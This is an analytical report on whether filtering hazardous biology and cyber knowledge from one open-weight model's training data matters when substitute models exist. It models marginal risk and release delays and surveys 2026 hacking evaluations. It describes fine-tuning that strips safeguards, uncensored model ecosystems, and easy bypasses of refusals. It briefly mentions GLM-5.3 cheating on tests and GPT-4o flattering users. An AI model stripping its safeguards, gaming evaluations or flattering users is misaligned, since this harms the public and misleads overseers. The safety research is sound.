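# Filtering Hazardous Knowledge from One Open-Weight Model When Others Already Carry It

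## What filtering does and why other models call its value into question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the trained numbers that turn a prompt into an answer, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models stay on computers that the developer controls, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface. Open release has large benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and people with little money can build on training runs they could not afford. But open release also gives everyone access to any hazardous knowledge the model has learned, meaning technical information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cyberattack.

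Filtering is one answer to that problem. The developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. But a developer can filter only its own data. Other firms in several countries also publish models, and someone who gets nothing useful from one model can download another. How much protection filtering provides therefore depends partly on models the developer did not make.

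### Why a released model is hard to protect

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A hosting site can remove the download page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, describes as a significant barrier for casual users. But anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it and can upload it elsewhere.

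*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, and it is downloaded more than three million times a month.

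Developers make most chatbots safe by refusal training. Once a model has learned from its main body of text, they train it further to decline dangerous requests. For closed models they add outer layers: classifiers that screen prompts and answers, monitoring for abuse, the power to close an account. Someone who runs the weights at home can simply leave those layers out. Refusal does travel with the model, but it changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training of a released model to remove safeguards or restore a harmful ability, strips refusal away quickly. Even against methods that researchers designed to withstand such tampering, a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. (The institute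 is a government body that tests advanced models.)

Running and retraining the largest open models takes expensive hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But one skilled person can alter a model for many others, because the altered copy can be shared as freely as the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

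### How filtering works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of training on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Before pretraining, the developer filters this text with a classifier, a smaller program that scores each document by how likely it is to contain hazardous material. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold, replaces them with other text or repeats of the remaining documents, and trains the model from scratch on the result.

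Most of the difficulty in filtering is deciding how strict to be. Much of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A strict filter therefore removes ordinary virology along with the dangerous pages, while a lenient one lets dangerous pages through. The developer may not discover a bad choice until the end of an expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

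O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most thorough of the early public tests. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same architecture and the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on the unfiltered collection. For the others, the team built a two-stage filter. The first stage kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspect terms, which cleared more than 90% of documents with almost no computing. In the second stage, a small classifier scored the remaining documents, using less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8.4% of the main collection's documents.

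To measure the effect of filtering without handling real weapons knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology close to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format that scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in the second format. The team saw no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

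The filtered models drew attention because fine-tuning restored so little of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the released models further on the kind of biology text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards in earlier studies had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved, but O'Brien wrote in a plain-language summary that they were still well below the unfiltered baseline at the end. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which a company might do with no bad intent, did not increase their knowledge of the subject.

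Filtered models could still use hazardous information that somebody else supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each question with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine can therefore draw on hazardous knowledge that it lacks on its own. The team responds that an attacker who can search for the text has little need for the model. That argument is fair when the attacker only wants to look up a fact, but weaker when the attacker has the document and needs someone to explain it.

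They also concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand for little more money. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The WMDP questions and texts are fairly harmless, yet they cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise.

In the same month, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried six kinds of classifier on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the flagged documents. With the best filter, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model's margin over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to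 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. However, the model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the researchers did not study fine-tuning. They also found that the classifier that did best on specially written test documents gave no benefit when added to the filter for real training data, perhaps because web pages look different from the test documents. Results on such documents may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a filter.

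### What later work found

Casper and colleagues cite a study that found OpenAI's filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They add that developers seldom publish enough detail to show why one attempt works and another does not. They judge from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both draw on much the same knowledge.

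The strongest support for filtering since 2025 comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing single tokens from the training data for some and whole documents for others. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the token-filtered model to match it on medical text, and about 1/30 of the compute used to train the document-filtered model to match that one. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers want to use filtering on much larger models.

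The evidence on fine-tuning points the other way. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also dealt with medicine, found that a document-filtered model of about one billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after roughly 100,000 tokens of medical text. Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering raised that figure about twentyfold, to some two million. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, because *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether it could answer difficult questions. The gap is still wide enough to cast doubt on any single figure for how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering.

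*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to undo filtering. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of words, and the team kept viral proteins out of the training data. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, lost more ability on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins held steady. Further training on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most about $80 of computing. The team estimates that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. That estimate is based on a run like those of O'Brien and colleagues, who report that theirs did not close the whole gap. Full recovery may therefore cost more, but it would have to cost far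 more to deter a serious attacker.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) directly challenged the original result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released and found that the filtered model's advantage under fine-tuning could disappear or even reverse.

The case for filtering is therefore narrower than it looked in August 2025. Good filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model that people download, with little harm to its other abilities. For someone willing to retrain the model, finding the data and having the skill are probably much bigger obstacles than paying for the computing.

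### Marginal risk

Each of these experiments compares a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. An attacker, however, can also use any other model on the internet, textbooks, and search engines.

The risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible is usually called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) did much to popularize the term in this debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask anyone who warns of a danger from open models to identify the threat and the people behind it, then describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The next steps are to give evidence that open models increase the risk, assess how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and state the assumptions of the analysis. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia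 only duplicates an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete.

Marginal risk can differ sharply between harms. An early 2024 assessment found it low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. It can also change over time, and the finding on software flaws was based on the much weaker models of that year.

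Marginal risk has since entered mainstream policy discussion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents it as one way to assess open-weight releases, but cautions that small increases can add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk because each compares its model with the previous one, but the total increase may still be large. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their own framework. It does not weigh risks against benefits, it covers only dangers already identified, and it can show where developers would need to coordinate but cannot make them do so.

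O'Brien and colleagues relied on this kind of reasoning when they published their models, including the unfiltered one. They explained that the models were weaker than open-weight models of similar size already in circulation, though they did withhold the documents they had filtered out. The argument is sound, but it also weakens the case for filtering. If an unfiltered model adds almost no danger because people can already download better ones, then filtering that model would have prevented almost no harm.

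An attacker who has a substitute, meaning another available model good enough for the same harmful task, has no reason to spend even $100 restoring what a careful developer filtered out. The substitute does not have to match the new model in general, and it can have refusal training, since fine-tuning removes that cheaply. If the new model is more capable than any other available model, however, filtering may withhold something the attacker cannot get elsewhere. Most releases fall somewhere between these cases, which raises the practical question of what one developer's filtering changes if the knowledge can already be downloaded elsewhere.

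## How to calculate what one developer's filtering changes

The simplest case is an attacker who can download every published model, knows how good each one is, and uses the best. Give each model a score from 0 to 100 for how much it helps with one particular hazardous task. The attacker gets the highest score on the list, and the lower scores are irrelevant. If one developer's unfiltered model would score c, and the best of the others scores b, then filtering that model lowers what the attacker can obtain by

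max(0, c − b)

If c, the attacker's score with the developer's unfiltered model, is higher than b, the score with the best alternative, filtering lowers the attacker's best score by c − b. Otherwise it changes nothing. For example, if c is 60 and b is 20, filtering takes away 40 points, but if b is also 60, it takes away nothing, however well the filter works. The alternatives include textbooks and search engines, so b is never lower than what the attacker could manage without AI.

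The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes filtering lowers the model's score to b or below. If the filtered model in the first example still scores 50, the attacker loses 10 points instead of 40.

The combined effect of several developers' filtering can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 60, and nothing else scores above 20. Each developer will correctly calculate that filtering only its own model achieves nothing, but if both filtered, the best score available to an attacker would fall by 40 points.

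OpenAI did something close to this subtraction before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. The company assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It compared the results with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the specially trained versions scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight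 models, and released it.

The comparison probably overstated even that small lead, because the team gave the extra training to its own model but not to the rivals, which an attacker could also train.

The same work includes a rough test of filtering. OpenAI had cut the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, but the two models did about equally well on biology. The filtering therefore seems to have reduced gpt-oss's biology ability very little, even before subtracting what substitute models already provide. Halving some datasets is much milder than the removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

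Finding b is harder than doing the subtraction. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, let alone a competitor's. A developer that relies on a rival's advertised scores may set b too high and wrongly decide that its own filtering is pointless. The developer has less excuse for this when the rival's model is open-weight, because it can download the model and run the tests itself.

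Setting b also involves choosing a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The formula above uses the later one, which is right for estimating what one developer can change today. It is a poor measure of how much danger all releases together have created, because b rises as better models come out.

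### How long a substitute takes to arrive

Often no substitute exists yet, but one is likely to appear. Filtering then delays access to the hazardous knowledge, and the length of the delay depends on how many other developers are close to releasing a substitute.

Suppose that no available model is good enough for the task, and that n developers are independently working to publish one that is. Each succeeds at a rate of λ per year, with the same chance every week however long it has been working. At λ = 0.5, a single developer would take two years on average. The probability that it has published no adequate model after t years is e^(−λt). The probability that none of the n developers has published one is e^(−nλt), the same as for one developer working n times as fast, so the expected wait for the first adequate model is 1/(nλ) years. If one developer filters its models, n − 1 are left and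 the expected wait becomes 1/((n − 1)λ) years.

With λ = 0.5, the results are:

| Number of developers | Expected wait if nobody filters | Expected wait if one filters | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| 5 | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | about 5 weeks |
| 10 | 0.20 years | 0.22 years | about 8 days |

If there are five developers, another one would have published first anyway four times out of five, and the filtering changes nothing. In the remaining case, the filtering developer would have been first, and the attacker has to wait another six months on average for the next model. The average delay from filtering is therefore a fifth of six months, or about five weeks, even though most of the time there is no delay.

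The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal rates. Suppose the five developers still release a combined 2.5 models a year, but one leader accounts for 2 and the other four for 0.125 each. The expected wait if nobody filters is still 0.4 years. If the leader filters, the remaining rate is 0.5 and the wait rises to two years. If one of the slower four filters, the wait grows by about a week. A developer therefore can't judge well what its filtering achieves by counting competitors, unless it also has some idea of who is likely to release such a model first.

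If there were only one developer, filtering would keep the capability out of public hands indefinitely. Some models of AI release start from roughly that assumption. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest between an attacker and a defender in which a single laboratory's release decisions set the abilities of both. If the laboratory gives the defender early access, the attacker stays a generation behind until the public release. The laboratory's choice would be powerful if nobody else were building similar models.

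The waiting-time calculation also treats developers as independent, but they read each other's papers, buy the same chips, and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models (distillation). A single published advance may bring several of them to the same point within weeks. The gap between the first adequate model and the second would then be much shorter than the formula gives, and one developer's filtering would cause a shorter delay. A chip shortage that held back all the others would have the opposite effect. The chance of a release in any given week also probably rises over time because costs tend to fall, whereas the calculation assumes it stays constant.

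### Attackers with different ways to get a substitute

The calculation so far assumes that every attacker must wait for another public release, but a state agency has other options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes such differences between attackers in a mathematical model of open-weight release. The paper considers a laboratory that withholds a whole AI model, so its mathematical model needs some changes before it can be applied to a single capability withheld from an AI model that the developer publishes.

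Commey divides the people who might use a powerful model into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries, and defenders, such as software maintainers. When the laboratory withholds its model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at its own rate λ. This rate is the sum of the rates for each route: training their own model, theft, leaks, distillation, buying access through intermediaries, and releases by other developers. The case of n developers above is the special case in which other developers' releases are the only route.

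Commey's first proposition compares how long each group has the capability, counting later access for less than earlier access. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ and the yearly discount rate is ρ, it keeps a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted time it would have had with immediate release. Commey's illustrative values are λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, λ = 0.70 for defenders, and ρ = 0.35. The adversaries then take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and keep 73% of their discounted access, while the defenders take about 1.43 years and keep 67%. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

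The second proposition deals with a fixed date, and is more useful for filtering. Let q be how much the capability is worth to a group. By time t the group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release would raise that probability to 1, so the release adds

q·e^(−λt)

to what the group can expect to have at that date. Read in the other direction, this is how much withholding keeps from the group. Set q to 1 for everyone and t to one year. For sophisticated adversaries the result is e^(−0.95), or 0.39. For defenders it is e^(−0.70), or 0.50. After three years the adversaries' figure is down to 0.06, and withholding has almost stopped mattering to them.

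By contrast, an opportunistic attacker, who cannot steal a model, train one or find a seller, has a λ close to zero. Since e^0 is 1, a release adds almost the full q. Even at a rate of 0.05, equivalent to an average wait of twenty years, the one-year figure is 0.95. Withholding therefore works best against the people with the fewest resources.

Commey chose these rates for illustration. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute. The result also depends on q, which is just as uncertain. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but because the model is five times as useful to adversaries, a release still benefits them slightly more than defenders after a year.

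For a filtered model, q covers only the value of the missing knowledge, and a substitute is anything that supplies that knowledge. This is a natural reading because Commey already defines an adequate substitute relative to the task. For example, a model that can find software flaws may be no use for carrying out an intrusion.

Publishing the filtered model also lets an attacker try to restore the knowledge by adversarial fine-tuning, which is impossible when the whole model stays private. This route adds to λ. If sophisticated adversaries could restore the knowledge at a rate of one a year, their total rate would rise from 0.95 to 1.95, and the amount withheld after one year would fall from 0.39 to 0.14. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that computing costs would not slow such attackers much, though finding suitable data might.

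The adjustment is largest for opportunists, who may be unable to steal a model but can download one. Their λ is close to zero only while nobody else publishes an adequate model. If four other developers each release one at a rate of 0.5 a year, λ rises to 2, and after a year filtering withholds e^(−2), or about 0.14, of the full amount. If a good and convenient substitute is already online, filtering withholds nothing from them. Holding back opportunists is the strongest argument for withholding in Commey's model, and that argument largely disappears when others already publish the same knowledge.

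One skilled person could also supply many opportunists. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on the hosting site Hugging Face from which somebody had removed the safety training. Other people had repackaged each one in compressed form 2.4 times on average. One account's 192 models had led to about 1,800 compressed copies. These modifications remove refusals and do not restore filtered knowledge, which is harder. But if one person restored a model's filtered knowledge, that model could spread through the same channels, and others would not have to repeat the work.

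Dividing adversaries into two types is still crude. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Several of these directly affect the calculations above. An expert biologist gains less from a model's knowledge than a beginner does, so q is smaller for the expert. Time determines whether a delay is useful. Zhang's time scale runs from less than 24 hours to more than six months, and a five-week delay may stop someone acting on impulse but barely affect a group that plans for a year.

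Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some describe attackers with labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, while others do not describe an attacker at all. Two developers can therefore report marginal risk for quite different attackers, in which case, as Zhang points out, each is measuring from a different baseline.

### Attackers who stay with a familiar model

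The formula max(0, c − b) assumes that the attacker finds the best substitute and switches to it. Williams and colleagues examine that assumption in a related setting, where a company considers weakening its safeguards because a competitor's are weak. They point out that attackers may not know about the competitor's model or may find it hard to run, and so might stay with a better-known but less capable model.

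There is decent evidence that people use the models that are convenient. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to models without safety training, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The Dolphin family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is available by default in Ollama, a popular tool for running models on a personal computer, where a programmer can add it with one command. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, several months before a new automated tool caused a surge in the supply of modified models. In an earlier search, described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found more than 11,000 models of this kind, one of which had over 19 million installs.

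Cybercrime forums provide similar evidence. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied nearly 98,000 forum threads dating from November 2022 to December 2025. Most forum users who had taken up AI used mainstream commercial products. Users shared methods for getting around the safeguards of open models, but those models were generally slower, much less useful and demanding on hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who used two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, although open models with weaker safeguards were available. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and the two models flagged ten violations in total over more than 1,000 sessions.

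This may be changing. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that the barriers of access and cost had started to fall, partly because open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones. The forum data end seven months before that report, a long time in this field.

The result changes considerably if some attackers stick with a familiar model out of habit. Suppose 30 out of every 100 attackers would use a certain model, and an equally good one is available. The formula gives an effect of zero. But if only half of the 30 switch after the developer filters the model, the other 15 lose its help. Filtering could also backfire. If the familiar model scores 50 and a less well-known one scores 60, attackers who switch end up better equipped than before.

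The weight this deserves depends on the harm. Fraud and ordinary hacking do damage through large numbers of offenders, so hindering 15% of them helps somewhat. A biological attack might need only one capable group, which would have strong reason to look for the best model, so the maximum is the safer assumption for that kind of threat.

Habit is a fragile protection even against common crime, because a few intermediaries make many of the choices. According to 10a Labs, three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. The maker of a popular modified model can also switch to a different base model, and its users may never notice.

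### Substitutes that cover part of a task

A single score per model hides what each one is good at. After Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss its extra biology training, it did about as well as Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly better than the DeepSeek model on questions about laboratory protocols. It was clearly ahead of its open-weight rivals on a test of troubleshooting failed experiments. Kimi K2 was therefore already a full substitute for someone who needed only practical laboratory knowledge, but none of the rivals was a full substitute for someone who needed help with troubleshooting.

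Attackers can also combine models. Suppose a task has two steps, and both must succeed. Model A gives an attacker an 80% chance of success on the first step and 40% on the second, while model B gives 40% and 80%. Either model alone gives a 32% chance of completing the task, so the maximum formula gives filtering a value of zero. But an attacker who uses each model for its better step has a 64% chance, and filtering model A reduces that to 32%. Williams and colleagues think different models probably have complementary strengths like these.

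Points on a scale may not correspond to harm either. Suppose a task becomes feasible only at a score of 50. Filtering a model that scores 55 when the next best scores 45 makes the task infeasible, although the formula gives only 10 points. Filtering a model that scores 90 when another scores 60 removes 30 points and may prevent nothing. Commey avoids the problem by treating a substitute as either adequate or not, but this ignores everything in between. A developer would do better to run the subtraction separately for each important step and ask what an attacker could no longer do at that step.

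### Models the attacker cannot run

The best downloadable model can't replace a filtered one for someone who lacks the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that the company recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large AI models. The smaller version of gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary computers have. Hardware requirements matter to people who strip safety training from models, since 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards.

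The maximum should therefore cover only the models that a given attacker can run. Suppose a large model scores 70 and two small ones score 40 and 25. If the developer of the better small model filters it, the best score available to an attacker with a laptop drops from 40 to 25, while an attacker with a server can still use the large model. If the developer of the large model filters it instead, the best score available to the attacker with a server drops from 70 to 40, and the attacker with a laptop is unaffected. So filtering a small model can be worthwhile even when a much stronger unfiltered model is available, provided that no other unfiltered small model scores as high.

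This protection is temporary. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated that models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 match the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI put the average lag behind closed models at four months in 2026. The two estimates use different measures, but they suggest that a lack of expensive hardware delays an attacker by months.

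Attackers can also pay someone else to run a large model. 10a Labs describes a company, Venice.ai, that sells access to models without safety training, one of them for 20 cents per million input tokens. A company that rents out a model could keep records or close the attacker's account, which nobody can do with a model on a private laptop. But if an attacker accepts that risk, even a model that needs a room full of servers can be a practical substitute.

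## What downloadable models can already do

How much one developer's filtering keeps from an attacker depends on the best alternative the attacker can download. Public evidence about what those alternatives can do is good for cyberattack, because government institutes and security companies tested the leading open-weight models several times during 2026 and published the scores. The evidence is much thinner for biology and almost nonexistent for chemical weapons.

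### Kimi K3 in July 2026

In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 a few days before its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, published the weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit. GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that was previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, earned 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice on the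 target, with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it with 20 on average.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

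The network was an easy target. It had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route to the end. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody directs it and gives it access.

For a real attacker, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot then published the weights under a licence that, according to TechInformed, lets people use, modify and distribute the model, with extra conditions for some businesses.

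ExploitBench scores vary somewhat between evaluations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same month, scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, compared with 24% in the joint evaluation. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little, but Kimi K3's lead was larger. The GLM-5.2 assessment also reports much higher scores for two closed models, with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

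In late 2025, open-weight models could already substitute for one another, though at a lower level of capability. That November, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, with OpenAI's gpt-oss and several DeepSeek models. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on one hacking test, 50.5% to 42.2%, and lost to it on another, 40% to 49.5%. If Moonshot or OpenAI had filtered its model, an attacker with access to the others would have lost at most 8 to 10 percentage points, and only on the test where the filtered model had led.

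### GLM-5.3 and its staged release

Kimi K3 soon lost its lead. On 14 August 2026, less than three weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave vetted security partners access, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so attackers need less hardware to run it.

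A staged release like this gives defenders a short head start but does not remove knowledge from the model. Any refusals Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks were still easy to get around. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are less safe. But they also cite a CAISI assessment from September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

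Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). On CyberGym, which tests reasoning about software flaws, the company reported 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Outside testers at Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous model, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

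The security company Irregular tested models on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring the model to plan an attack in several dependent stages. GLM-5.2 solved none of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

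Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, although in some of these it had already found the flaw and used its memory only to confirm it. That code was ordinary published software, so a filter that removed attack code and hacking guides would leave it in the training data. Removing it too would probably make the model a much worse programming assistant.

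Software makers often publish a security fix some time before the update reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used such fixes to attack the Firefox browser. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company hosting the model blocked the work.

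The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so the first attacker to try this would probably pay more than $1,000. The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, none of which succeeded. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might change that. They also reported a previously unknown flaw that the recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it in late October.

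The value of filtering can disappear quickly. Suppose another developer had planned to release a model at the end of July that would score 45% on ExploitBench without filtering. The best model already available for download was Kimi K3, at 32%, so filtering could have kept up to 13 points from attackers. A month later GLM-5.3 was also available, and if Z.ai's score of 54.4% is comparable, filtering could have kept nothing from them. Whether attackers have caused much real harm with GLM-5.3 is disputed, but this calculation depends only on whether they can download it.

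### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it in July 2026 by finding an earlier closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

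UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also treated the simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it had fewer of them and because a model that gets stuck may either lack hacking skill or have lost track of a long task.

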